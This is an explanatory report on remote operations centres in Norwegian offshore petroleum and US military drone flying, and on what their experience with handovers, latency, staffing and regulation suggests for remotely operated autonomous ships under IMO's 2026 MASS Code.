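# Remote operations centres in petroleum, defence and spaceflight, and their lessons for autonomous ships

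## What a remote operations centre does, and why shipping looks to other industries

A remote operations centre (ROC) is a place away from a vehicle or installation from which people operate some or all of its functions. Oil companies run offshore platforms from such centres, air forces fly drones from them, and space agencies have commanded spacecraft from them since the first years of spaceflight. Shipping started later, in the 2020s, when survey companies and cargo owners began to open centres ashore for ships that sail with few or no people on board. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, adopted its first safety code for such ships.

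IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* defines a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) as a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. The definition covers both an uncrewed survey boat and a fully crewed cargo ship with one function run from land.

The words "some or all" in the definition of the centre matter for the same reason. In June 2026 an uncrewed boat named PIONEER, owned by the company ACUA Ocean, spent more than 100 hours at sea off Plymouth. MarineLink's *ACUA Ocean USV Collects 100 Hours of Continuous Multi-Domain Data* reports that a centre in Plymouth controlled the boat while a second team near Cheltenham ran its radio direction-finding equipment. On the larger ships of Ocean Infinity, a marine survey company, a small crew stays on board while specialists ashore control the survey instruments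 and watch for marine mammals, so a centre may never steer the ship.

### The control loop

A remote operations centre works as a loop, whatever it controls. In *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025) drew this loop for one control station and one generic ship.

The control loop starts with the ship's sensors, such as radar, cameras and engine gauges. Computers on board turn the readings into one model of the ship and another of its surroundings, and a data link carries both ashore, where a display presents them as pictures, sounds and sometimes vibration. The remote operator, a qualified person who operates some or all of the ship's functions from the centre, uses the display to form a mental picture of the situation and make a decision. Sometimes the operator only needs to talk to the harbour office, another ship or any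 crew on board. Otherwise the operator enters a command, the link carries it back, and the ship's control system moves the rudder or changes the engine speed. The sensors register the ship's response, and the loop repeats.

An officer on a ship's bridge also works in a loop, but can look out of the window, feel the ship roll and hear the engine labour. A remote operator has only what the sensors measure and the link delivers. The operator also has to deal with latency, the delay between an event at the ship and its appearance on the screen, or between a command and its effect. A ship at 10 knots covers about 5 metres a second. If the picture takes one second to reach the shore and the command takes another to return, the ship travels about 10 metres before the rudder starts to move, not counting the time the operator takes to think.

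Neurohr and colleagues classified the ways remote control can go wrong, using their diagram. A communication channel with no backup can suffer interference, a screen can fail, and an operator can misread the data, do the wrong thing, do nothing, or lack practice with the joystick. They also adopted a category from road-vehicle safety for cases where every part meets its specification but the specification is not good enough. For example, the display might show old data without an adequate warning, or show so much that the operator misses what matters. These failures deserve the most suspicion in a new industry, because an inspection for broken parts will not find them.

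The loop has to give the operator situational awareness. IMO defines this as perceiving the surroundings and the state of the ship's systems, comprehending what they mean and projecting what they will become, a definition that closely follows one the engineer Mica Endsley published in 1995. Suppose a fishing boat appears on the radar. The operator perceives the echo, understands that the boat is crossing from starboard and that their own ship must therefore give way, and foresees that the two will pass dangerously close in six minutes. If the picture is out of date, all three steps suffer, because the later ones build on the first. Even with a good picture, an operator who has just turned to a ship may see everything on the screen and understand little of it. IMO's Code therefore requires that people who take over have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness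 before they assume responsibility.

### Monitoring, supervisory control and direct control

An operator's role can be monitoring, supervisory control or direct control. In monitoring, the operator watches and assesses while someone or something else runs the ship. In supervisory control, the operator sets goals, watches and intervenes while a machine does the moment-to-moment steering. In direct control, the operator continuously steers the ship from a distance. ISO/TS 23860, the international vocabulary for autonomous ships, divides supervisory control into strategic and tactical control. In strategic control, an operator instructs a whole fleet, for example on a fuel-saving policy. In tactical control, an operator adjusts the route or speed of one ship while its automation continues to steer.

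The Japanese ferry *Olympia Dream Seto*, which sails between the main island of Honshu and the island of Shodoshima, is an example of monitoring. In December 2025 the government certified it as a passenger ship with an autonomous operating system. Baird Maritime's *Autonomous navigation system retrofit completed on Japanese ferry* describes a link between the ferry's bridge and an office on land that lets people there monitor the voyage and support the crew. The crew remains on board.

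The offshore company DEME has ordered two survey vessels, due for delivery in 2027, that will work under supervisory control. According to IO+'s *Unmanned ships will be performing more and more work at sea* (2026), they will follow pre-planned routes and avoid collisions by themselves, while operators in a control centre watch and can step in.

Direct control is most useful for berthing. In a case described by Neurohr and colleagues, a ship under its own automation approaches an awkwardly shaped harbour and signals for help at the entrance. The operator ashore first tries to influence the automation and, if that is not enough, takes over individual functions. Locks present the same difficulty. Latency affects direct control the most because every small correction has to pass through the link. A ship approaching a quay at half a metre a second travels a metre in two seconds, which is a long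 way when the quay is so close.

The centre's role depends on who is on board. When a crew is on the bridge, people ashore can only monitor. Without a crew, they become supervisors, because nobody else can act. IMO therefore says that everyone responsible for managing a MASS, on board or ashore, should always be able and prepared to take over from the automation. A ship may also operate in several modes during one voyage, and the owner has to describe in advance when and how it changes from one to another.

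### Where supervisory control came from

The theory began in the 1960s, when Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how people control a mechanical arm when they see its movements late. Anyone operating an arm on the Moon from Earth would face this delay, because a radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to go there and back. Ferrell found that people made a small movement, stopped, waited for the result and moved again. This was safe but slow, and the time lost grew with the delay. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed putting a computer at the remote site. The person would send it a goal, such as grasping an object, and the computer would make the quick corrections without waiting for signals from Earth.

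Sheridan and William Verplank applied the idea to remotely operated undersea machines in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). Sea water blocks most radio, so a deep vehicle without a cable communicates by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres a second and can carry few images. A command takes two seconds to reach a vehicle three kilometres away. With that delay and so few images, an operator on the surface cannot steer the vehicle well but can supervise it.

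The report's best-known part is a scale of ten levels for dividing decisions between a person and a computer. At the bottom, the person decides everything and the computer carries it out. Halfway up, the computer chooses an action and performs it if the person approves. One level higher, it performs the action unless the person stops it in time. This difference matters a great deal in a control room, because the computer now treats a lack of response as approval, even if the operator is looking elsewhere. At the top, the computer decides, acts, and informs the person only if it judges that the person should know.

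A single ladder of automation levels cannot properly describe a machine that collects information entirely by itself but leaves every decision to people. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided the work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and allowed each part its own level of automation. The IMO now lists almost the same parts in its definition of a control action. A ship therefore has no single level of autonomy. Owners must set out, for each function, which people or software perform it, who supervises them, and whether each of these is on board or ashore.

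### Shipping's centres in late 2026

Survey work has gone furthest. Ocean Infinity runs several uncrewed vessels at once from one centre for coastal surveillance in the Middle East, by its own account in MarineLink's *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*. The company acknowledges that the whole operation is harder to organise, and that engineers have to design recovery in advance because nobody is on board to repair a fault. In August 2026 it agreed with Singapore's port authority to trial remote operations in the port's waters. At the announcement, a Singaporean minister said the company's Armada fleet was the first in the industry to receive a statement of compliance for remote operations from DNV, a company that checks ships against technical rules, as CNA's *MPA, Ocean Infinity to trial autonomous and remote marine operations in Singapore* reported. The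 trials are to inform how such vessels might safely enter port waters later, so routine traffic there is still some way off.

OMS Group, which surveys routes for subsea cables, opened its own centre in Singapore in September 2026. Its vessel pilots work in the same room as the survey specialists and project teams who need the data. MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* adds that the pilots are certified master mariners and that the company keeps a continuous professional watch rather than leaving the vessels to unsupervised autonomy.

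The Norwegian company Reach Subsea has the most thoroughly documented record. Its 24-metre Reach Remote 1 maps and inspects the seabed with no crew on board. *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord* (Fenstad, 2026) reported that it and its sister vessel were sailing in the North Sea and Australian waters, and quoted a company vice-president as saying that Reach had to convince the authorities its control was at least as good as on a crewed vessel. The Norwegian Maritime Authority has since given Reach Remote 1 a trading certificate as a cargo ship, which is in effect full approval for commercial work in European waters, according to Baird Maritime's *Reach Subsea secures pipeline inspection contract with Equinor*. The contract with Equinor, an oil company, covers about 3,500 kilometres of pipeline, part of it assigned to a conventional crewed ship. Together with two other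 Equinor jobs, it was to fill most of the uncrewed vessel's time from April to September 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *Reach Subsea Secures Equinor Contracts for Uncrewed Vessel Operations* (2026).

Reach Subsea's uncrewed vessels had passed 600 days of operation by the time of the company's report on the first quarter of 2026, according to Baird Maritime's *Reach Subsea reports weak first quarter results on low utilisation*. This is real experience for a new kind of ship, but it equals less than two years of sailing by a single vessel, which is too little to show how often rare accidents happen.

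Remote operation is harder to introduce on cargo ships. The all-electric ferry *Marit* was meant to cross the Oslofjord with no one on board. In July 2026 it was still awaiting final approval and carried two people who could take control, according to Krogness in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*. The economics also differ. Remote control lets a survey company replace a large ship with a small one, and Krogness puts the reductions for Reach Remote 1 at 90 per cent in emissions and 75 per cent in crew. A cargo ship has to stay big enough for its freight. Håvard Nordahl, a researcher at the Norwegian institute SINTEF Ocean, argues that cargo ships must therefore become independent enough for one crew to oversee several of them. If Nordahl is right, the business case for remote cargo ships depends on this arrangement, which survey fleets have only begun to try.

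### The MASS Code: scope and timetable

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code at its 111th session (13 to 22 May 2026) and invited governments to apply it from 1 July 2026. The Code is voluntary and aims for the level of safety, security and environmental protection expected of a conventional ship. A centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates, and a human master remains responsible for the ship in every mode of operation.

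IMO limits the Code to cargo ships that fall under the first chapter of SOLAS, the main international convention on safety at sea, and excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service. That chapter generally applies to ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. A 24-metre survey vessel is too small, *Marit* stays within Norway, and the *Olympia Dream Seto* carries passengers. Governments can still apply the Code to smaller ships, and IMO invites them to do so as far as practicable. Unless they do, the Code would not cover much of the kind of remotely controlled sailing done so far, although that experience is supposed to inform its rules.

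MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* reports that IMO plans to work on a mandatory version of its voluntary Code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. In the meantime, governments and companies will report how the voluntary Code works in practice, in what IMO calls an "experience-building phase". IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations thought the dates unrealistic and proposed entry into force in 2036. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious, but kept the target of adoption in 2030 and left room to revisit it. It ran out of time to discuss how the experience-building phase should work.

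That task passed to the committee's next session, scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026). As of 5 December, the timetable is therefore unchanged, and IMO has not yet decided what experience it will collect or in what form.

### Three older industries

Shipping therefore has to write binding rules within a few years, with little experience of its own and little research on remote operation. Neurohr and colleagues cite a review of risk models for automated ships in which only two of the studies explicitly dealt with communication between ship and centre. Shipping has long borrowed its methods of risk analysis from other industries. The chemical industry developed one common method for finding hazards in the 1970s, aerospace and nuclear engineers developed another, and a method for estimating human error comes from offshore petroleum.

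The natural next step is to borrow other industries' experience of running the centres themselves, and shipping has begun to do this. *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres* (Jung, Harre and colleagues, 2023), a survey for the European Maritime Safety Agency, includes three aviation projects and one railway project alongside its maritime cases. It has no chapter on petroleum, military drones or human spaceflight, although these have some of the longest practical records.

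In petroleum, operators control wells, valves, pumps and processing plant. Norwegian companies set up shore centres to support their platforms in the early 2000s and have run whole platforms from land since the late 2010s, mainly because every person offshore needs a helicopter seat and a bed and is exposed to the risks of the journey. Military crews control aircraft. Since the early 2000s the United States Air Force has flown drones in foreign wars from bases at home, which keeps pilots out of danger and most of the crew thousands of kilometres from the front. Space agencies control spacecraft, and NASA has directed its crewed flights from Houston since 1965. A probe to Mars cannot carry people, and a crewed spacecraft has no room for the engineers who understand its systems.

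Shipowners want lower costs and smaller vessels, and they worry about recruitment. Krogness cites an industry estimate from 2021 that the world would lack about 89,000 ships' officers by 2026. These motives are closest to those of the petroleum industry, and they affect how much difficulty shipowners will accept in order to operate remotely. A space agency tolerates delays and loss of contact because it has no alternative, whereas a shipowner can put the crew back on board if the operations centre disappoints.

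## Moving a control room ashore: the Norwegian oil and gas fields

Norwegian oil companies took a quarter of a century to move control of a staffed platform to land. They began in 1993 with a small platform that had no crew and was controlled from a neighbouring one. In 2019 they began controlling a platform with about 70 people on board from an office in Trondheim.

A platform's control room does the work that a bridge and an engine control room do on a ship. Its operators watch pressures, temperatures and flows, adjust the wells and the processing plant, and respond to alarms. Hepsø and Parmiggiani, in *From Integrated to Remote Operations*, describe how this worked in the 1980s and 1990s. One or two operators sat in a room on the platform and in some cases looked after dozens of wells. They spoke by radio to field operators, who walked around the plant, read instruments by eye and turned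 valves by hand. Engineers on land normally worked from eight to four on weekdays, and the satellite link carried too little data for them to follow events as they happened. Before companies could move the control room ashore, they needed a better link and some substitute for the field operators.

### Control from a neighbouring platform

The Embla field began production in 1993 with no permanent crew on its platform. Operators monitored and controlled it from Eldfisk, a larger installation nearby (Norwegian Petroleum Museum, *Naming ceremony for Embla*). A 5.2-kilometre bundle of seabed cables made this possible, with three power cables and eight fibre-optic lines for data and telephone traffic (Norwegian Petroleum Museum, *Embla 2/7 D*, 2017).

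Embla was an easy place to start. It is a wellhead platform, which holds the valves on top of the wells and sends the oil and gas elsewhere for processing. Eldfisk receives Embla's output, so the people there already had to know how much was coming, and they could look after a few more wells from a control room that Eldfisk needed anyway. ConocoPhillips's *Utslippsrapport for 2024, Embla-feltet* still describes Embla, which the company operates, as an unmanned platform controlled from Eldfisk.

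Older platforms needed more work before they could be controlled remotely. Hadland's *Operations centre opened* describes how the company converted two staffed platforms on the neighbouring Ekofisk field. In 1995 it put the first under the control of a platform 115 metres away, connected by a bridge. The second followed in 1996, at a distance of about five kilometres. The company simplified the production process, removed surplus equipment and grouped maintenance into campaigns, so that a team could do many jobs in one visit. Remote control would have brought little benefit if a platform had still needed a mechanic every day.

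ConocoPhillips later made control of another old platform, Eldfisk Bravo, depend on whether anyone is on board. Maintenance crews control the platform themselves during a campaign, and the neighbouring installation takes over when they leave, according to Offshore Engineer's *ConocoPhillips to Control Eldfisk 2/7 Bravo Platform Remotely*. Nobody on board therefore has to depend on a distant operator.

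### Ekofisk and integrated operations

Control from land required a cable to shore, and in 1999 a fibre-optic link connected ConocoPhillips's Ekofisk field to the company's office at Tananger, outside Stavanger. The company first used the link to give advice. It opened an onshore drilling centre where engineers could see the same images on large screens as the drillers offshore. Specialists called out to a problem had previously spent half their time travelling. The centre cost 30 million kroner and, by the company's calculations, paid for itself in seven months, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *New drilling centre and integrated operations*.

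About 20 such centres followed, for tasks like monitoring wells and planning transport. One of them, the onshore operations centre, opened in December 2004 and linked the offshore control rooms with the specialist teams on land. Hadland writes that it also began to operate some platform functions remotely.

The industry called this way of working integrated operations. Companies defined it differently, but they all used shared data and new working methods to bring people on land and offshore closer together. The industry's association estimated that integrated operations could raise production by 8 to 10 per cent and cut operating costs by up to 30 per cent, and the government repeated the figures in a 2004 white paper.

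These were forecasts, and later experience changed the view of where the gains came from. In a review for the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, *Verifikasjon i forbindelse med samtykke til oppstart av Valhall kontrollrom land*, Johnsen, Antonsen and Korsvold (2011) examined a new onshore control room. They observed that the gains seemed to come from better planning, maintenance and production, not from moving posts ashore. Integrated operations appeared to create more jobs on land without large cuts offshore. A shipowner may therefore find a centre that only advises the crew worth having, but it is unlikely to make the crew much smaller.

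### Valhall: the wells move ashore and back

BP tried a bolder arrangement at Valhall, a North Sea field with staffed platforms. In 2012 it gave control of the wells to operators at Forus, near Stavanger, while their colleagues offshore kept control of the processing plant and the safety systems. According to Offshore Energy's *PSA Inspects BP’s Control Rooms on Valhall (Norway)*, a continuous sound and video link joined the two control rooms, and BP wanted them to function as one.

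Norway's petroleum safety regulator had asked SINTEF to check the plan before giving consent. Johnsen and colleagues interviewed staff, went through control-room checklists and worked through scenarios ranging from normal operation to the loss of all communication. They praised much of BP's technical preparation and its early involvement of employees. Their main worry was timing, because BP was about to start up a new processing and living platform with its own control room. Managers wanted to move control of the wells ashore before the platform started up, while employee representatives wanted to wait until it was running well.

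SINTEF advised BP not to move control of the wells ashore at the same time as it started the new platform. BP could move control while the old control room and its experienced crew were still in place to take over if something went wrong. Otherwise, it should start the new platform with the wells controlled offshore and move control ashore later. Either way, the people making the change would have something familiar to fall back on.

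On weekdays the shifts ashore changed at 07:00, 15:00 and 23:00, while those offshore changed at 07:00 and 19:00, so an operator who worked ashore from 15:00 to 23:00 would spend four hours with one offshore crew and four with the next. Operators offshore complained of noise and feedback on the sound link, and the video had sometimes dropped out. Johnsen and colleagues recommended a single electronic log, joint training, clear rules for what to do if the link failed, and reconsidering whether people in the two rooms could work the same shifts.

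Trade unions opposed the whole arrangement. *Offshore oil industry experiments with remote control* (Fouche and Adomaitis, 2013) quotes a union representative at BP who asked, "Would you board a plane without a captain?" and wanted to know what would happen if communication failed during an emergency. An official at another company argued that colleagues who are unsure of something need to sit down and talk, and feared that different working hours would cause people to miss information. In a survey by the union Industri Energi of its members at Valhall, 69 per cent felt less safe after the change, 31 per cent felt as safe as before and nobody felt safer. The union was campaigning against the change at the time, and the survey measured feelings of safety, not accidents. The result was still a problem for BP, even if the risk had not risen, because a control room depends on the trust of the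 people out on the plant.

BP replied that safety had improved because engineers at head office could help the operators immediately. The Labour Ministry upheld the regulator's approval, reasoning that the offshore control room could always carry out a controlled shutdown. This addressed the risk of losing the link to shore but not the objection about teamwork.

In November 2015 BP moved control of the wells back to the platform. The regulator's audit, Petroleumstilsynet's *Rapport etter tilsyn med kontrollromfunksjoner på Valhall PH* (2016), gives no reason for the decision but does describe the staffing. Before the move, three operators worked offshore and two ashore. Afterwards, three people did the whole job in one room. If three people could do the work of five, splitting it between two rooms was expensive.

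The return also caused problems. BP had not analysed how the merger would affect the operators' workload, which the regulator treated as a breach of the rules. BP also calculated the alarm load by averaging over a week or a month and dividing by three operators, although every alarm appeared on all three workstations. The company answered that each operator knew which alarms to handle and lost very little time sorting them. The regulator agreed that the duties were clear, but BP had not measured the time spent sorting. Operators also had to learn one another's jobs on the night shift because there was no time during the day. A shipowner who puts a crew back on board should expect similar problems, because reversing a move is a new change that needs its own analysis and training.

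### Valemon: cameras in place of field operators

In November 2017 Statoil (now Equinor), the largest Norwegian oil company, opened an onshore control room in Bergen for Valemon, a North Sea gas field whose platform would be empty most of the time. Equinor's *Norway's first platform to be remotely-operated from land* (2017) presents this as the first case in the country. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as remote operation, because Hadland cites a 2011 article in a company magazine headlined "Ekofisk 2/4 A and Embla 2/7 D are controlled from land" (in Norwegian).

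*Remote operation of Valemon* (Gjertsen, 2016) set out the plan. People would stay on the platform for 14 days and then leave it empty for 28. A team of 17 would do the planned maintenance, and a team of five could fly out if something broke. To keep two operators in the Bergen control room around the clock, Statoil needed 14 people in seven shifts, and one shift at a time would work offshore. The nearby staffed platform Kvitebjørn would approve work permits and manage emergencies, so some responsibility would stay at sea with people close enough to help.

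Statoil had designed Valemon to be run from shore. It is a simple, highly automated plant that shuts itself down if it loses contact with the control room. Kvitebjørn processes its light oil and supplies its electricity. Two communication routes are always open, and the screens in Bergen look like those in the original control room, which stayed on the platform. Even so, Gjertsen had to ask which rules applied to a control room in an office building, because the offshore industry had not written its technical standards for one. Shipping regulators have a similar gap to fill, because their rules are written for ships with the bridge on board.

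More than 150 cameras were to replace the field operator whenever the platform was empty. Hepsø and Parmiggiani call the field operator's task "check and report". Operators make regular rounds, using their senses to find leaks, strange sounds and other signs of trouble. If control room staff see an odd reading, they send an operator to look. Field operators have often spent years on the same platform with the same colleagues, and they know what the platform normally sounds like.

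Sensors and cameras let the control room answer more questions without sending anyone to look. Sand, for example, comes up with the oil and wears away pipes and valves, and checking for it used to be dirty manual work on the platform. The readings moved first to the local control room, and later a specialist could monitor them from anywhere in the world, so an interesting remote job replaced a dirty one on deck. The change required many sensor trials, new standards for measuring erosion and changes in working practice.

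When everybody worked on the platform, operators could use smell, vibration, temperature, sound, sight and contact with other people, according to Johnsen and colleagues. After a move ashore, they have sound and pictures over a network. A person on an inspection round may notice an unexpected fault that no camera was pointed at. A ship's engineer also checks machinery in person, for example by putting a hand on a bearing, so a shipowner who removes the engineer needs to decide which of these observations to replace with instruments.

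Gjertsen worried that workers might feel uneasy when they entered a platform that had stood empty for weeks, and that operators ashore might have too little to do. He also asked how well people who communicate only through screens can trust one another and share an understanding of what is happening. These were questions for the design team, and Statoil planned to study them before the changeover.

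### Ivar Aasen: a staffed platform run from Trondheim

Ivar Aasen, a platform operated by the oil company Aker BP, always has people living on board. Adomaitis (2018), in *Offshore Platforms Controlled from Land*, reported that about 70 people, including four control room operators, worked on the platform, 175 kilometres off the coast. Unlike Eldfisk Bravo, it would be controlled from shore with a crew on board.

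The company had planned this from the beginning. According to the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, the development plan that the authorities approved in 2013 required that operators be able to control the field from land. Aker BP therefore built two identical control rooms, one on the platform and one in Trondheim, so operators would find the same controls in the same places in either room.

The control room does more than run production. Aker BP's *Ivar Aasen now operated from Trondheim* lists monitoring the plant, following all activity on the field and activating work permits. A work permit is formal permission to do a particular job, and it lets the control room keep one team from opening a pipe while another welds next to it. The operators are also involved whenever a ship or helicopter arrives inside the 500-metre zone around the platform. Even the officer of a conventional supply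 ship therefore relies on someone in an office in Trondheim when coming in to Ivar Aasen.

#### The changeover

Production at Ivar Aasen started in December 2016, controlled from the offshore room. During 2017 and 2018, Aker BP tried operating with both the offshore and onshore rooms (Hooper, 2023, *Taking the next step in offshore digitalization*). The regulator, Petroleumstilsynet, inspected the plan for the final changeover in August 2018, and its *Rapport etter tilsyn med kontrollromløysinga for Ivar Aasen* (2018) describes the plan step by step.

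Experienced operators from the platform would staff the Trondheim room first, while Aker BP hired extra people to replace them offshore. During a verification period, Trondheim would have control for a 12-hour day shift. The platform would take control back at night, when the room ashore would be empty. The verification period would last at least until every shift had taken part, and Trondheim would then keep control around the clock.

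Under this arrangement, control passed between the platform and Trondheim twice a day, so the crews routinely practised handing over in both directions. The platform still had a complete control room and people who knew how to use it, and if something went wrong in Trondheim, they would be in charge again by evening. A ship that keeps its bridge could go through the same stage on its ordinary voyages, but the owner of a ship built without one has to find another way to test the people and equipment ashore.

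In the long run, newly hired operators would take over in Trondheim. They would first work offshore to learn the plant, then return for a week three or four times a year. The former control room operators would stay on the platform as field operators, but take turns in Trondheim to keep up their control room skills so that they could take control if the link failed. Aker BP's project report conceded that it would be difficult to unite the two groups as one team, because they would work different shifts and have more handovers. The unions had raised the same point at Valhall five years earlier.

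#### What the regulator objected to

The regulator found one breach of the rules, which require that operators be able to bring a platform to a safe state even if the programmable part of the emergency shutdown system fails. On Ivar Aasen, only the control room on board had this function, and Aker BP had not planned to install it in the otherwise identical room in Trondheim. In October the company told the regulator that it would install and test the function before moving control permanently, and the regulator gave its approval on that condition (Petroleumstilsynet, *Samtykke til bruk av kontrollrom på land for Ivar Aasen*, 2018).

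The regulator also found weaknesses that it did not classify as breaches. Aker BP had set out to make control from land as safe as before and to improve health, safety and the environment on the platform. In its final report, the company concluded that control from land would be equally safe if it dealt with the risks it had identified, but it found no short-term improvement. The regulator criticised the company for not explaining why it had missed the second aim.

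Aker BP had mapped how control room operators communicate, and it said at the inspection meeting that 40 to 50 per cent of this communication was face to face. The project report omitted this figure and did not discuss informal conversation or contact with the drilling contractor. Instructions can be given by radio instead, but it is harder to replace the field operator who stops by for coffee and mentions that a pump sounds odd. The figure comes from one platform, but a shipowner could easily measure the same thing on a ship's bridge before moving anyone ashore.

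#### What Aker BP gained

Aker BP moved the Ivar Aasen control room ashore to Trondheim in January 2019. According to World Oil's *Aker BP operates Ivar Aasen from Trondheim, onshore* (2019), the company expected higher revenue because reservoir specialists would sit closer to the operators, and lower costs over time from new digital tools. The former operators stayed on the platform in new jobs and the rest of the offshore staffing was to stay the same, so the move did little at first to reduce the number of people at sea.

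Hooper writes that Aker BP had left the platform's control room intact and ready for use. She works for Siemens Energy, which supplied the control system, so her favourable account is not independent. Aker BP's decision to build its next large development around the same idea is better evidence that it was satisfied.

### One room for several platforms

That development is Yggdrasil, but before it Equinor had a second staffed platform, Martin Linge, under control from land. The French company Total had planned for onshore control from the start. In 2013 it told Fouche and Adomaitis that with fewer people offshore, an evacuation would need fewer helicopters. Equinor, then called Statoil, bought the field, and the expected start slipped from 2016 to 2020. The Petroleum Safety Authority Norway eventually gave consent to use the platform together with its onshore control room. Like Ivar Aasen,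 Martin Linge has a permanent crew, while operators on land control it.

However, a company saves little if each control room runs only one platform. In *MultiKon*, Hepsø (2018) presented a research project on how to run several unmanned platforms from one centre. He argued that the business case for remote operation depends on how many installations one location can control safely while keeping production efficient.

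At Valemon, filling two control room seats around the clock took 14 operators. If the same two seats can cover four similar platforms, each platform needs the equivalent of three and a half operators. If every new platform requires two more seats, each one still needs 14, and the company has only moved its control room staff to a cheaper place. The platforms must also run efficiently, because a company that oversees ten platforms from one room but lets them stand idle half the time loses more than it saves. Håvard Nordahl's argument that one crew must be able to oversee several cargo ships follows the same logic.

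The project team asked whether an operator could keep track of platforms in different states, such as one starting up while another shut down, and whether someone in a hurry could send a command to the wrong platform. They wanted to know what would happen if two platforms had trouble at once, when a maintenance crew that had landed on a platform should take control, and how everyone would know who had it. Hepsø also asked whether someone who had never set foot on an installation could solve a complicated problem there.

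For the screens, MultiKon considered a separate display for each platform, one display that combines them all, and a layout that sorts platforms by condition. Separate displays make it harder to confuse two platforms but force the operator to keep looking from one screen to another. With platforms sorted by condition, some operators would watch everything that is running normally while others concentrated on a platform in difficulty.

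Hepsø pointed out that platforms are easier to run together if their alarms, symbols, automation and equipment are alike. For shipping, this favours sister ships over a mixed fleet. Some differences will always remain, because each platform has its own wells and reservoirs and each ship meets its own weather and traffic.

Companies can also share specialists without sharing operators. In 2026 Aker BP stabilised an underwater well at its Idun Nord field with a team at a centre in Haugesund. The team controlled an underwater robot from shore and coordinated with the crew of the vessel above it. Offshore magazine's *Remote Idun Nord subsea intervention delivers time savings for Aker BP* compares the 12 hours this took with an offshore rotation of up to 14 days. This overstates the time saved, because it compares hours of work with the length of a stay at sea. But no specialist had to travel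 to the vessel, which was already there for another purpose.

Aker BP plans to run the whole Yggdrasil development from a centre and control room in Stavanger, according to PortNews' *Aker BP sends Hugin B topside to Yggdrasil in the Norwegian North Sea*. Of its three platforms, Hugin A will have living quarters, while Hugin B, a wellhead platform, will normally be empty, much like Embla. Munin is the most ambitious because it will process oil and gas without living quarters or a helicopter deck, and maintenance crews will visit only once a year. The last large deck section left the yard in July 2026. By then, Aker BP had connected the field to the onshore power grid and raised its cost estimate from 12.1 billion dollars to between 12.5 and 13 billion, according to Offshore magazine's *Aker BP switches on power from shore for North Sea Yggdrasil project*. The company still expected to start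 production in 2027.

Munin also raises Hepsø's question about local knowledge most acutely. Operators at Ivar Aasen learn the plant by working on it for several weeks a year, which is impossible on a platform that people visit once a year. Aker BP intends to substitute practice ashore. Hooper describes plans for two full-scale simulators, one for training operators, and a continuous programme in which they rehearse critical situations. Nobody can tell how well this will replace experience on the platform until it starts up.

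## Splitting a crew between two places: military drones

Aker BP planned to pass control of Ivar Aasen between the platform and Trondheim twice a day, but only during a trial period. The United States Air Force passes control of its large drones between continents on every flight. A launch and recovery crew near the runway controls takeoff by direct radio. A mission crew in the United States then flies the aircraft by satellite and hands it back for landing.

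The Air Force calls this remote split operations. It used the method for the Predator, which it retired in 2018, and still uses it for the larger Reaper. According to *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the method sends fewer people overseas and lets one base fly several aircraft, which simplifies supply and command.

### One flight from take-off to landing

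Clausen's *Flying the RPA mission*, an Air Force account of a typical remotely piloted aircraft (RPA) flight, begins with the launch and recovery crew. The crew works at an airfield near the area of operations and controls the aircraft through an antenna on the ground. The radio signal travels in a straight line, so the aircraft has to stay within the antenna's line of sight. The crew starts the aircraft, takes off and flies it through the traffic around the airfield.

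While the aircraft climbs, the launch crew switches on the aircraft's satellite terminal. Technicians check the link, and the mission crew takes control at a suitable altitude. The launch crew then has no part in the flight and can prepare another aircraft. The mission crew flies the aircraft to the working area and keeps it there for as long as the fuel and the task allow. One flight outlasts a working day, so several mission crews take turns flying. Control therefore also passes between people in the same room.

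The mission crew flies the aircraft back towards the airfield. The launch and recovery crew then takes control over the direct link, lands the aircraft and shuts it down. In 2009, for example, the launch and recovery crew was in Kandahar, Afghanistan, and the mission crew was at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, according to Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009).

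Latency explains why the pilot in Nevada did not land the aircraft. Communication satellites of this kind usually orbit about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, and a radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up to one and down again. The pilot therefore sees what the aircraft was doing at least a quarter of a second ago, and commands take at least another quarter of a second to reach it. Processing the video adds to the delay.

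A half-second delay hardly matters in level flight at several thousand metres, but it matters just before touchdown, when the pilot has to raise the nose by the right amount at the right moment to slow the descent. If the aircraft responds late, the pilot may think the first command was too weak and add a second. Both then take effect, the nose rises too far, and the pilot pushes it down just as the aircraft has begun to sink again. Pilots call this a pilot-induced oscillation, and each correction can make it worse.

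It can happen even without a satellite link. Air Education and Training Command's *Road to Wings Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2020), a handbook of Reaper accidents for student crews, describes a flight that returned early with a faulty camera system. The mission crew handed the aircraft back as usual, and the launch and recovery crew tried to land it at its maximum normal landing weight. The aircraft bounced seven times, broke its landing gear and skidded off the side of the runway. The pilot had not practised landing such a heavy aircraft in those conditions. The Air Force had put the Reaper into service without a simulator suitable for training crews to take off and land. It has since given every operational squadron a certified simulator and fitted the aircraft with laser altimeters that measure height precisely below 100 feet.

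### The mission crew and the analysts

Two people operate the aircraft during the mission. The pilot, usually an officer, flies it. The sensor operator, an enlisted member of the Air Force, points the cameras and warns the pilot of alarms and unusual readings. A mission intelligence coordinator gives them information about weather, terrain and threats.

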